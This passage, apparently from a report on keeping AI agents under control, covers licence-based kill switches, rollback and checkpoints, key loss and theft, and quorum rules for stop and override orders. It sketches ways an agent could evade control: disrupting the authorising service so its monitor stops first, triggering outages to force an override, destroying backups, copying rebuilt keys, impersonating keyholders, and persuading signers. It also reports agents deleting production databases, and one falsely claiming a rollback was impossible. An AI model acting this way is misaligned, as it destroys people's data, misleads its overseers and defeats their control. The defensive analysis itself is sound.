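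Chip licences can soften the effect of an outage because the chips keep working until their allowance runs out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that the owner has time to restore communications, send the requests by satellite or even carry them on a storage device. But a chip with enough allowance to survive a three-day outage can also run for three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. A designer who relies only on a dead-man's switch must therefore trade tolerance of outages against speed of stopping. A separate stop order helps because the company then needs to wait for the allowance to run out only if the order fails.

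Power cuts are a particular problem for the security blocks because their allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on. After even a brief cut, every chip in a data centre would need new licences before it could do any work, possibly while the network was also down. The firmware version loses the unused part of its current licence in a power cut, but it can store several others and restart without help. Storing licences is convenient for honest owners, but it also lets dishonest ones stockpile them.

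Failing closed also creates a new way to halt legitimate work. An attacker who cannot forge a signature could still cut a cable or flood the authorising service with requests until it stops responding. Blaze saw the same danger in making Clipper chips shut down after too many bad access fields. Petrie's security goals include preventing people from using the blocks to stop legitimate users, and a flaw in the blocks could also stop them.

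An AI system might benefit from disrupting the service that authorises it. Suppose the wholesaler's fraud monitor depends on the same service as the agent it watches, but the agent has more allowance left. If the agent disrupted the service, the monitor would stop first and the agent could then work unwatched. The company could prevent this by making the agent's permission depend on the monitor, so that the agent stops whenever the monitor does.

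Repeated outages also tempt people to bypass the safeguard. Somebody will suggest a setting that lets jobs run while the authorising service is down. That setting would be an override, and an agent trying to keep running would have a reason to cause an outage. A company that needs such a setting should protect it at least as carefully as the original switch.

### Lost and stolen authorisation keys

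If a regulator lost every copy of the private key that signs licences, or somebody destroyed them, nobody could issue new licences. Every chip that depended on the key would use up its allowance and then stop forever, because the matching public key is part of its circuits and cannot be replaced. This would do more damage than the cryptologists' loss of an election key, which meant they had to hold one vote again.

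Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each one gives thieves another target. Petrie also recommends using hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without revealing it.

A thief who stole the licensing key could issue unlimited licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also identifies forged licences as an important risk. The thief could keep using the key unnoticed, which makes it more like a stolen escrow key than a stolen stop key in this respect. A forged licence only lets a chip keep running, and the owner of a smuggled chip is unlikely to report it.

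On the other hand, the thief could not use the key to shut down anyone else's chips, because a licence can only give permission. This makes a dead-man's switch safer than a remote off-switch for owners who fear sabotage by thieves. The switch doesn't protect owners from the authoriser, who can stop their chips by doing nothing.

Recovering from a theft would be difficult. In the hardware version, the authoriser cannot remove the public key from existing chips, so those chips would keep accepting the thief's licences. In the firmware version, the manufacturer could send out an update with a new public key, but a smuggler would have good reason not to install it. Someone who stole the manufacturer's own signing key could also make firmware that skipped the licence check.

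Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one key. The authoriser could also use different keys for different batches of chips. If it divided a million chips into a hundred batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips rather than all of them. But Petrie's main security goal begins at 10,000 chips, so the batches would probably have to be smaller.

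## Can a system be rolled back safely?

Stopping an agent does not undo its mistakes. If the wholesaler's engineer halts the agent at three o'clock, the stock database still holds whatever the agent wrote a minute earlier, and the suppliers still have its orders. The company can restore an earlier version of the model, the agent's memory or its working files, but it can repair effects on the outside world only by taking further action.

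Rollback is already common in business. *Safe to Resume?* cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Researchers have paid rollback less attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works, most of them about agents that keep information from one task to the next, and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from a corrupted agent state succeeded or what it cost.

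The survey covered only part of the research, and its searches deliberately favoured work on rollback and related subjects, so the true share may be even lower. It also counted research rather than products, and several popular coding agents save checkpoints. Companies therefore have some tools for rollback but little evidence about how well those tools work.

### Going back to an earlier model

The model is usually the easiest part of an AI system to roll back. It is a large set of numbers produced by training, and running the model doesn't normally change them. A company that has kept the file for an earlier version can load it again.

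In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick, partial remedy. The next day it began switching users back to the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours.

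Several things made the rollback easy. The previous version had served the same users a few days earlier, so OpenAI knew it worked. OpenAI also ran the model on servers it controlled, whereas it could not have recalled downloaded copies. Users noticed the fault within days, and the model had no control over the servers that switched between versions.

OpenAI learned more about the flattery from its users than from its tests. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI went ahead. The rollback also could not undo the effects of advice the flattering version had already given. For example, it would not restore a job that someone had quit on that advice.

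An agent has more parts to roll back than a chatbot. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into the model, its prompts and policies, its memory, its tools, the code that coordinates them, and the constraints on what the agent may do. If the wholesaler's agent is overpaying a supplier because of a false note in its memory, restoring last month's model won't help, because that model will read the same note.

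### Memory and working files

Suppose the agent misreads an email in March and saves a note in its memory with the wrong price for tea. By June it has copied the price into a summary of supplier terms and written a monthly ordering procedure based on that summary. If the engineer deletes the note, the summary and the procedure will still contain the mistake. The engineer could instead restore the whole memory from a February backup, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since.

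A more precise repair would require a record of where each item in memory came from, so that the engineer could find everything derived from the misread email. Ding and colleagues point out that agents often destroy this information when they summarize their notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers and finds little evidence on repairing derived items, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

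Working files are easier to restore, if the checkpoint includes them. *Safe to Resume?* describes three common kinds of checkpoint. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves the agent's progress, such as its conversation and pending steps, but not its files. Cline, a coding agent, copies the project's files after the agent changes them or runs a command. E2B, which rents out isolated computers for agents, can copy the whole computer, including running programs, which restores more but takes more storage.

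Even a copy of the whole computer leaves out the bank, the suppliers and everybody's inbox.

### Compensating for what has already happened

A compensating action is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as issuing a refund or cancelling an order. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a systematic way to use compensating actions, called a saga. The designer divides a long task into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If a later step fails, the computer runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

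For the wholesaler, a delivery might involve booking a lorry, ordering forty crates of tea, paying a deposit and promising a shop a delivery date. If the shop turns out to have closed, the software requests a refund of the deposit, cancels the tea and then releases the lorry. Ding and colleagues found recent designs that apply this method to AI agents. The method works only if somebody has written these compensating actions in advance and other people cooperate. The supplier, for example, may refuse to return the deposit.

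Some effects have no real compensation. If the agent emails the company's price list to a competitor, the competitor will still know the prices after an apology. Delaying such actions is often better. If the company holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, the engineer can cancel one by deleting it from the queue. The delay would be annoying in a conversation with a customer but would hardly matter for a monthly price list.

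Rollback can also make the agent repeat an action. If the engineer restores a checkpoint from before the agent ordered the forty crates, the agent has no record of the order and may place it again. Ordinary software often prevents this by attaching a unique number to each request, so that the supplier can ignore a second request with the same number. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an AI agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second may differ from the first, and a number computed from the text would differ too. The surrounding software should therefore assign the number to the task and keep a record of it that the rollback doesn't change.

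### When the agent can reach the copies

Coding agents have deleted production data (the live data a business depends on) several times since 2025. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a company's live database and told the founder that a rollback was impossible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that Replit's rollback feature then restored the data. If the founder had believed the agent and not tried the rollback, the data would have stayed lost.

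In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, and with it two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes how he let an AI agent use Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud computers according to a file listing what it manages. The agent was supposed to delete some duplicates but destroyed the real system, and the automatic backups were lost too. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

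Grigorev took most of the blame. The agent had advised keeping a new project separate from the course platform, and Grigorev had overruled it to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month.

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 also ended better than it first appeared. Railway, the cloud provider, recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post says that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours.

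Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent had used, deleted data immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. This simple change is effective because it gives people time to recover data that an agent deletes.

Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. Companies should not count on such luck. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season, months of work, from a production server, so the show could not air. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes agents that deleted a user's home directory and the emails of a safety director at Meta. The director thought the agent had lost an instruction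 to wait for approval when it summarised their conversation.

Kaya and colleagues also ran 9,468 trials in which small AI models did ordinary jobs on nine kinds of database, with hazards hidden in the tasks. With the databases' default settings, the share of trials in which protected data was permanently lost ranged from zero (of 432) on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra did well because it automatically copies a table before deleting or emptying it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL because the experimenters had cleared a log that might have helped restore its data.

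In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Its instructions in one task were to tidy up everything the application didn't use, and in another to free disk space. A backup is large and idle, so it is an obvious thing to delete, and an agent with permission may do so without any hostile motive.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The criminals also attack backups, because a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. In early 2024 the security company Sophos published a survey of 2,974 IT professionals whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers had tried to reach the backups in 94% of these organisations, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Of the victims who lost their backups, 67% paid, compared with 36% of those who did not.

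Sophos sells protection against ransomware, and people may not know about every failed attempt, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. They are still a better guide than the accidents to what a capable opponent would try. An AI system that wanted to keep a change it had made would have the same reason to attack the copies.

The wholesaler should therefore keep its checkpoints under a separate account, on a machine that fetches data from the agent's server. If the agent's server sent the copies, it would need a password for the backup machine, and the agent might find that password. The wholesaler can also set the storage to prevent anyone from deleting or overwriting a copy before a set date. This costs money because the company cannot free the space early, even if it stored something by mistake.

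A copy is also useless if nobody can restore it. Since the accident, Grigorev's system has built a new database every morning from the previous night's backup and run a simple query on it. It then keeps that database ready as a replacement until the next day. A query that counts rows will detect an empty or unreadable backup, but not subtle corruption.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Suppose the wholesaler saves a checkpoint every hour and deletes each one after four hours. At 10:20 the agent makes a harmful change to the stock database, and the engineer discovers it at 15:00. The system deleted the last clean checkpoint, from 10:00, at 14:00, so every checkpoint the engineer could restore contains the harmful change.

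The delay in detection was four hours and forty minutes, longer than the company kept its checkpoints. Retention must exceed that delay. It must also allow for the gap between checkpoints, because the last clean copy may be almost an hour old when the harm occurs. To be sure of having a clean copy, the company needs:

retention > delay in detection + interval between checkpoints

With these numbers, retention must exceed five hours and forty minutes. (Here, slightly more than five hours would have been enough, because the change came only twenty minutes after a checkpoint.) The engineer also needs time to work out when the trouble began, so the first response to an alarm should be to pause deleting old checkpoints.

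Some tools limit the number of checkpoints instead of their age. *Safe to Resume?* reports that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps at most twenty per project by default and makes one before it changes files. Twenty checkpoints might last a week on a quiet project, but a busy agent could replace them all in a few minutes. A company that wants to guarantee how far back it can roll a system needs to set the limit in hours or days and have enough storage.

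Nobody knows the delay in advance, and the agent's own reports are a poor guide. Kaya and colleagues found that after at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent's report was missing or useless, usually because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. The wholesaler would do better to check some of its stock against the database every week. If these checks reliably find errors within a week, it should keep checkpoints for more than a week.

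False memories may need much longer. If an agent records the wrong price in March and first uses it in June, the delay begins in March. An agent can also carry a mistake through most of a single task. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through. In the larger of their two collections, the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. If each step took equally long, recovering a ten-hour job with that gap would require a checkpoint nearly seven hours old.

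Keeping every hourly checkpoint for a year would require 8,760 copies. The company could instead keep hourly copies for two days, daily ones for a month and monthly ones for a year, about 90 in total. The older copies are further apart, so restoring one may discard several weeks of good work. Even in the 10:20 example, a restored copy from 10:00 would have lacked five hours of legitimate stock changes. The engineer might use that copy only to check what the damaged records should contain, and leave the rest of the database alone.

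### When the old state has an old flaw

Restoring a checkpoint can bring back flaws that were fixed after it was saved. Suppose that on Monday the wholesaler's agent will accept a new bank account from anyone who claims to be a supplier. The programmers fix this on Tuesday. On Friday the database fails, and the engineer restores the whole server from Monday's copy. The database works again, but Tuesday's fix is gone, so the agent will again accept bank accounts from people who falsely claim to be suppliers.

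Device makers have a strict way to prevent this with firmware. Each release carries a security version number, protected by the manufacturer's signature, and the device has a counter that can only increase. Some devices store the counter in tiny fuses, which a chip can blow but not repair. It works as follows:

1. When the device starts, it checks the signature on the firmware.
2. It compares the firmware's number with the counter, and refuses to run the firmware if the number is lower.
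3. Once a release with a higher number has proved that it works, the device raises the counter to match.

If release 8 repairs a serious flaw and the counter has reached 8, the device will reject release 7 even though its signature is genuine. A signature proves who made the firmware, but not that it is still safe. Petrie's chip licences depend on this protection when they are implemented in firmware.

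The drawback is that if release 8 has a fault of its own, the owner cannot go back to release 7, and the device may be useless until the manufacturer supplies release 9. Google's Android 13 update for Pixel 6 phones in 2022 raised such a counter, and owners could no longer return to the old builds of Android 12. Google later published special builds of Android 12 for developers with the higher number, which in effect let them return to the old system without the old flaw.

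A safeguard against harmful rollbacks can also block useful ones. Malware called BlackLotus got past Windows' startup protection by installing an old startup program that Microsoft had signed before discovering a flaw in it. In May 2023, Microsoft released a way to block old startup programs but left it off by default, because a computer that blocked them could no longer start from existing recovery discs and system backups.

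A company running an AI agent can instead keep a list of versions that must not run. It can add Monday's agent to the list and still let the engineer restore Monday's data. The company can also remove a version that was added by mistake, whereas it can't undo a blown fuse. But anyone who can edit the list can bring back a flawed version, so the list needs the same protection from the agent as the checkpoints do.

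Sometimes the fault lies in the task itself. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to read the records of 95 failed runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it placed the cause in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements. The runs also came from research tests in which agents almost never affected outside systems, so recovery in a real business could well be harder.

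### When the restored parts no longer agree

Companies often restore only some parts of a system, and a rollback never restores the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* found that even faithfully restoring a checkpoint can combine pieces of an agent's state that never belonged together, which can undermine the agent's safeguards.

Grigorev's accident shows how much damage a mismatch can do even when nobody intends it. The agent unpacked an old archive and replaced the current Terraform file with an earlier one, which was also genuine. The instruction to delete everything in the file had made sense for the newer file, which listed only duplicates, but the earlier file listed the production system.

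A rollback can also restore data without restoring permissions. In a separate test without AI models, Kaya and colleagues ran 22 typical mistakes on four kinds of database and then restored the data from the minimum backups that the makers recommend. The backups recovered all the protected data. But when a mistake had created a new administrator account on MySQL or MariaDB, the account survived, and an engineer who checked only the data would have missed it. The backup covered the application's data but not the list of users.

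The opposite error is to restore permissions that the company has since withdrawn. Ding and colleagues propose that an agent's authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen again. The wholesaler should therefore keep the agent's permissions and the record of used override orders outside the checkpoint, where a rollback cannot change them. Otherwise, a rollback could restore the agent's access to a bank account or make a used override order valid again.

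A careful rollback would take these steps:

1. Stop the agent and suspend the deletion of checkpoints.
2. Restore a copy from before the trouble began, on a machine with no connection to the outside world.
3. Install every security fix made since that copy, and apply the current permissions.
4. Erase again any personal data that customers have asked the company to delete since then.
5. Compare the restored records with those of the bank and suppliers, and correct the differences.
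6. Let a person decide whether to reconnect the agent.

This could easily take a day. A company that cannot wait that long might restore the database first and let its staff place orders by hand.

### Old checkpoints and old keys

The cryptographers who opposed key escrow recommended destroying old keys, since forward secrecy depends on it. The wholesaler cannot destroy its old checkpoints because it may need them months later. But keeping a year of checkpoints also means keeping that year's salaries, customers' addresses and any passwords the agent wrote down.

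Encrypting the checkpoints protects this information from thieves, but the company then has to keep the keys for as long as it keeps the checkpoints. This is a small version of key escrow, with the same risk that one stolen key could expose a year of data. If the company loses the keys, it loses the backups too. Encryption also doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file it cannot read.

The company still has options the escrow agents lacked. It can use a new key pair each month and put only the public key on the backup machine, which can then encrypt checkpoints but not decrypt them. The private keys can stay in a safe, with a spare copy somewhere else, because nobody needs them until a checkpoint has to be restored. When a month's checkpoints expire, the company can destroy that month's private key, which makes every copy of those checkpoints unreadable, including any that somebody forgot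 to delete.

Opening a safe takes too long for the checkpoints that engineers need most often. The company could use a separate key for checkpoints from the last two days and keep it within the duty engineer's reach. A thief who stole that key could read two days of data, but would have to break into the safe to read the rest of the year's.

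## Who should hold the power to override, and how is it divided?

If only one manager holds the key to the wholesaler's old checkpoints, that manager may lose it or hand it to an impostor. Spare copies help only if the key is lost. The company can reduce both risks by dividing the power among several keyholders and setting a quorum, the minimum number who must act together. It can do the same for orders that lift a restriction on the agent.

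### Splitting a key

Clipper's designers split each unit key into two shares, and investigators needed both, so the loss of either would have made the other useless. Shamir published a more flexible method in *How to Share a Secret* in 1979. The paper starts with eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

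Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. To require three keyholders, a computer picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each keyholder one other point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and there are five keyholders. The computer picks two random numbers, say 6 and 2, and uses them to build the curve:

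q(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x²

For each keyholder from 1 to 5, it calculates q(x), divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. Keyholder 1 gets 4, because q(1) is 15. The five shares are 4, 5, 10, 8 and 10. (A real system would use a huge prime number instead of 11.) Any three keyholders can work out the curve. For the first three, the algebra comes down to:

secret = 3 × 4 − 3 × 5 + 10 = 7

Two keyholders who combine their points learn nothing about the secret. For each of its eleven possible values, exactly one curve matches that value and passes through both points, so all eleven remain equally likely.

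The company can also issue new shares of the same secret by picking a new curve that starts at the same height. A thief who stole two shares last year then cannot combine them with one stolen this year to recover the secret.

The drawback is that someone has to reassemble the secret to use it. Shamir imagined a machine for signing company cheques that would accept any three executives' cards, rebuild the signing key, sign the cheque and destroy the key. If the wholesaler's agent controlled that machine, it could copy the rebuilt key and sign later cheques without the executives.

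A quorum signature avoids this. Each keyholder has a separate private key and signs the same order with it. The enforcement point checks the signatures and acts only if enough different keyholders have signed. Nobody assembles a master key. The company also has a record of who approved the order and can replace one person's key without changing anyone else's.

The wholesaler should therefore use quorum signatures for stop orders and overrides. Secret sharing suits the keys to old checkpoints, because decrypting a file usually requires the whole key. The company can rebuild that key on a computer the agent cannot reach.

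### How much safer is a quorum?

Assume that each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through theft, bribery or deception, and that these chances are independent. An attacker who needs three of them succeeds with probability:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five keyholders. Their sum is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single keyholder.

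A larger quorum is harder to capture but also harder to assemble. The table shows both effects, first for keyholders who are each reachable 90% of the time, then for those who are each reachable half the time.

| Keyholders needed | Can act, if each is reachable 90% of the time | Can act, if each is reachable 50% of the time | Enough are compromised, at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 96.9% | 22.6% |
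| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 81.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 50.0% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 3.1% | 0.00003% |

A three-of-five quorum looks excellent in the second column, but 90% is optimistic if the company needs an answer within ten minutes on a Sunday night. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviewed 77 systems for recovering keys, mostly to digital money, and only three included any user testing. In one of these tests, 18 people each gave five physical shares to friends and later collected enough to meet a three-of-five threshold. The method worked, but arranging the recovery could take days or weeks.

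The calculation also assumes that the keyholders fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some weakness that compromises all five at once. The risk becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

That is almost ten times the risk without the shared weakness. Adding people hardly helps, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared weakness. With nine keyholders and a quorum of five, the risk is still about 0.010. The wholesaler would gain more by making its five keyholders less alike, for example by giving them different kinds of device and choosing people who don't all report to the same boss. It should also avoid having all five rely on the same incident summary, particularly if the agent wrote it.

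### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which converts a name such as example.com into a computer's numerical address, has used a quorum since 2010. Digital signatures let other computers check that the address is genuine. Those signatures ultimately depend on one private key, which signs the keys for the root zone, the top level of the system.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. It normally holds four ceremonies a year, each to sign the keys needed for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part to activate the device. They also need ICANN's staff, who control the building and the safes. The participants follow a published script, and anyone can watch online.

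Seven other people hold shares for recovering a backup of the key. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, quotes an ICANN manager as saying that any five of them could recover it if disasters destroyed both coasts.

The ceremonies work well partly because nobody is in a hurry. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one for several days without harming the internet. That April, when the pandemic had stopped most travel, some crypto officers mailed their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. The participants signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but it temporarily gave ICANN's staff more of the power.

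Replacing the root key takes longer still. The first replacement was in 2018. ICANN explained in July 2026 that it had originally planned one every three years, but the pandemic and then a change of signing devices delayed the second. It published the new key in January 2025, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* scheduled the key to take over signing twenty-one months later, on 11 October 2026. By July 2026, more than 95% of the computers that report which keys they trust had adopted it. Verisign, which handles the root zone's routine signing, described the process as smooth and predictable.

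Computers that update automatically must keep receiving a new key for 30 days before they trust it. If somebody stole the old key and used it to introduce their own, ICANN would have a month to notice. The wholesaler should copy this precaution by requiring a quorum's approval and then a waiting period for each new keyholder, because anyone who can quickly add three keyholders to the enforcement point's list doesn't need to compromise the existing ones.

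### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Most measures that make unauthorised use harder also add something that could fail when an order is genuine.

The United States forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Under this two-person rule, each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. For an immediate launch, a second centre must also send the command, and crews elsewhere in the squadron can cancel it.

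The two-person rule is less useful when a whole group cannot be trusted. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft guarded by only a few Americans. The crew receives the code only with an authorised order. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

People who worry most about "always" have a reason to weaken such locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros so that the lock would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the keyholders themselves had defeated the safeguard. A company could easily do something similar by letting three busy managers keep their signing devices in the same drawer.

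These controls also divide the power to carry out a decision much more than the power to make it. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic, but nobody has to agree that it is wise. If an adviser or a faulty warning system had misled the president, the order would still pass every check. The wholesaler would have the same problem if one manager decided on an override and two others only confirmed that the manager had signed it. The other signers need enough time and information to decide for themselves.

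### Who replaces a lost key?

Keyholders lose phones, forget passwords and leave the company, so somebody needs the power to issue new keys. But an attacker who can get a new key issued doesn't need to steal an existing one.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested this on websites that protect accounts with a second check besides the password, such as a code from a phone. They opened accounts on 71 sites, pretended to have lost the second check, and got back into 52% of the accounts. In most of those cases access to the account's email was enough, so someone who had broken into the email could have done the same. They were locked out of the other 48%, which would be a serious failure for an honest user.

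Security questions can let in other people and lock out the account's owner. In a 2009 experiment that Amft and colleagues cite, acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months.

A company's help desk has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the M&S chairman, Archie Norman, blamed "sophisticated impersonation" that involved an outside company. Muhammad Yahya Patel, a security adviser quoted by Computer Weekly, thought it was much simpler. He said the attackers phoned an outside service desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a new password. Norman told MPs that the attackers had done more than that and had used a real person's details to present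 themselves.

Either way, somebody persuaded someone with the power to help. M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance. Its *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* recorded £131.3 million in costs related to the incident, not counting any lost sales, and £100 million in insurance payouts.

Business Wales passed on advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that companies should review how help desks identify staff before resetting passwords, especially for staff with extra privileges. This matters even more for keyholders. If one help desk can reissue all five keys after a phone call, that shared weakness makes the quorum look safer than it is. An AI agent that has read years of company email would also have many personal details it could use to impersonate a keyholder.

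The wholesaler could require two other keyholders to meet the person before approving a new key, and notify all five. It should also cancel the old key. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that many designers explain how to recover a key but neglect what should happen afterwards. In 46 of the 77 systems, recovery restores the same secret or an equivalent one, so a thief who took the original can still use it.

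### Can an AI system talk keyholders round?

An agent that cannot forge a signature may try to persuade people to sign. Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no significant difference overall, though the results depended a lot on the model and the setting.

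Newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to research them. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them about 13 points more.

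Speed is probably part of the explanation. The AI systems answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the experimenters made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

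The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This is less reassuring for an override than for elections, because an agent trying to get a restriction lifted only has to keep the keyholder persuaded until they sign.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported that a conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points in one experiment. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A keyholder might therefore sign an override without being fully convinced it was right, and a test that measured only opinions could miss this.

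The agent may also have months to earn a keyholder's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI system. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. The study was very small and the partners recommended different apps, so the exact gap means little. Still, an engineer who has worked with a helpful agent every day for a year may find it harder to refuse the agent's requests than a stranger would.

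*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an override. In it, 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser that had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to set up a website tried to get access to the user's whole home folder. Across all the scenarios, people did what the hidden goal required 65.4% of the time, though some might have made the same choice anyway.

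Other participants had a second, weaker AI model that watched the conversation and privately warned them of manipulation. This cut the rate to 30.4%. But when the adviser had no hidden goal, the warnings made people too suspicious, and the share of good decisions fell by 8.6 points. When an honest coding agent asked for a folder it needed, warned participants usually offered it a few specific files instead. Granting a narrower request in this way would often be a good response to an override request too.

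At these rates, a quorum can be easier to sway than a single keyholder. If an agent could sway each of five keyholders independently with probability 0.654, it would win at least three of them 77% of the time. With the warnings, the same calculation gives 17%, compared with 30.4% for one person. Requiring a majority protects against persuasion only if each member is more likely than not to resist it.

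Real keyholders would probably resist better than these participants, who had little at stake and no training. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. One common reason for doubt is that people outside a paid study rarely spend fifteen minutes arguing about politics with an AI system. This is less reassuring for keyholders, whose job may include reading the agent's messages.

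Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI systems told to promote a conspiracy theory became much less effective when they were also told to use only accurate information. The wholesaler should give its agent that instruction, but cannot rely on the instruction if the agent itself is the problem.

The agent could make requests only on a short form that states which restriction it wants lifted, for how long and why, and have no private conversations with keyholders. All keyholders would see the same form and could take their time over it. At least one should check the main factual claim without the agent's help, for example by phoning the approved supplier to ask whether its warehouse has burned down.

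### One person to stop, several to resume

An engineer who sees the agent emptying the company's bank account should be able to stop it without waiting for two colleagues. If each keyholder is reachable only half the time, a three-of-five quorum has a 50% chance of being available, which is far too low for a stop order. But giving the agent unlimited spending power should require more than one person, however urgent the request sounds.

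The wholesaler can let any one of the five keyholders stop the agent, but require three to agree before it resumes or a restriction is lifted. The agent would then have to mislead all five or keep them from acting to prevent a stop, and win over three to get a restriction lifted. Delay usually favours caution too, because the agent stays stopped or restricted while the keyholders argue.

This rule makes needless stops more likely. The figures in the table give a 22.6% chance that at least one of the five is compromised, and one is enough to halt the agent. Honest mistakes will be more common than compromises. If each keyholder stops the agent by mistake once a year, and it takes four hours to assemble a quorum each time, the company loses 20 hours a year. If fifty employees had the same power, it would lose 200 hours. Five people already make it very likely that someone can stop the agent,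 so the extra keyholders would add little.

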